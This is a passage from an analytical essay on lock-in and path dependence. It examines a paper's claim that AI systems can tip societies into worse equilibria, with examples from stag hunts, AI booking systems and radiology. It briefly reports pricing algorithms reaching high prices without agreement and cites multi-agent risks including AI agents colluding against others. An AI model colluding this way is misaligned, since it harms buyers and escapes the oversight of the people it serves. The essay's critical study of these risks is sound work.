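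These groups didn't lock in to the worse platform either. From one round to the next, 27% of players changed platform, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland explain this by simple learning, in which players return to choices that have paid well before. They found that starting on the worse platform still made players about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one, though this effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

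### Could a well-aligned AI system tip a society?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, bring lock-in into the debate about AI. They argue that an AI system can do exactly what its designers and users want and still make things worse, because other people, institutions and AI systems adapt to it. If this moves a society from the basin of one equilibrium to the basin of another, the system's equilibrium selection risk is

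welfare in the old equilibrium − welfare in the new one.

A positive number means the society ends up in a worse equilibrium. For example, an AI adviser could do the same damage as the false rumour about scarce stags if enough hunters asked it for a guaranteed meal and it correctly told them to hunt hare. Everyone would end up with 1.5 instead of 3, so the adviser's equilibrium selection risk would be 1.5 per hunter, even though it did what its users asked.

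Despite its name, this measure is the size of a loss, not the chance of one. It depends on how one defines welfare, which Trivedi and colleagues leave open, mentioning the total payoff and the payoff of the worst-off agent as options. In Yang and colleagues' example, where a temporary change raised the total payoff but left one population poorer, the risk is −1.2 if welfare is the total payoff and 1.8 if it is the payoff of the worst-off agent.

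The definition also compares two equilibria of the same game, although the paper says a powerful AI system changes the payoffs. A new technology can remove the good equilibrium altogether without locking anyone in, as the new link does in Braess's paradox.

Trivedi and colleagues support their argument with models of tipping points, Arthur's work on lock-in and the naming experiments by Centola and colleagues. They also attribute several harms to existing systems: recommendation algorithms increase polarisation, pricing algorithms come to charge high prices without any agreement, automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, and people who habitually navigate by GPS form weaker mental maps.

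These cases support the claim that people and programs adapt to AI systems, often badly, but they are much weaker evidence of lock-in. American share prices recovered most of their losses within an hour of the flash crash. The pricing studies mostly use simulated markets, and the high prices benefit sellers, so the problem is a conflict of interest between buyers and sellers more than a failure to coordinate. A driver who has lost the habit of reading maps can practise again without waiting for other drivers to do the same.

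The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies three ways groups of AI agents can fail: by not coordinating on a shared goal, by coming into conflict, or by colluding against others. The causes it lists include competition that favours undesirable behaviour and feedback between agents that adapt to one another. But the foundation's summary said in February 2025 that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, while Trivedi and colleagues call the failure they describe "already widespread". The disagreement is partly about which systems count, since Trivedi and colleagues include recommendation and trading systems that are much simpler than today's agents.

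### Who would organise the switch?

Two imagined cases in Trivedi and colleagues' paper show that how long a problem lasts can depend on who would gain from fixing it. In one, AI booking systems reserve tables that nobody will use, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Diners can't get a table while tables stand empty. But a restaurant that charged a deposit for each booking would fill more seats, even if its competitors didn't charge one. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect this problem to be short-lived, and they are probably right.

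The other case, in which radiologists come to rely on AI diagnosis, is a better candidate for lasting harm than the restaurants. Senior doctors lose their unaided skills and junior ones never acquire them. A hospital that wanted to preserve these skills would have to pay for slower work and extra training, and the doctors it trained could leave for another hospital. The whole profession would share the benefit of having people who can catch the AI's mistakes. If the last doctors with the old skills retired, it might be impossible to restore those skills quickly at any price.

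Switching could be easier for AI agents than it was for typists, because a developer can update every copy of its model at once. If that model ran more than 60% of the agents in a stag hunt, the developer could move the whole population to stag by itself, and it would have a reason to do so if customers paid for the improvement. When many companies run the agents, each gains little from organising a switch. If a developer's customers are the sellers who profit from high prices, it has no reason to change anything.

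Trivedi and colleagues doubt that competition alone will solve such problems. They argue that it favours cooperation only when partners meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish bad behaviour, whereas AI agents are often anonymous and easy to replace. That's a fair objection to relying on competition among the agents, but a marketplace owner could still require agents to identify themselves because honest trade brings in more fees.

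It is harder to say what anyone knows about the alternative. Trivedi and colleagues argue that nobody can observe in advance how a society will respond to a new kind of system. If so, a bad outcome is at most second-degree path dependence, because whoever deployed the system couldn't have known better. But Trivedi and colleagues also propose testing AI systems among people and programs that adapt to them, which could reveal some of these responses before deployment. If such a test costs little compared with the possible loss, skipping it is an avoidable error, though a test with simulated people might mislead.

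The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis want evidence that a better arrangement was reachable before calling an outcome a failure. Trivedi and colleagues reply that by the time the evidence is clear, the technology may be too entrenched to change. The calculation with technologies A and B supports both positions. Delay raised the cost of starting B from 63 to 207, but anyone who spent 63 early on a technology that turned out no better would have wasted it.

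A direct test of lock-in would be to withdraw an AI system from some markets or hospitals for a while, leave it running in others, and see whether the old behaviour returned. Unlike a comparison of conditions before and after deployment, this would distinguish hysteresis from harm that ends when the system is withdrawn. Trivedi and colleagues report no such test for any of their cases.
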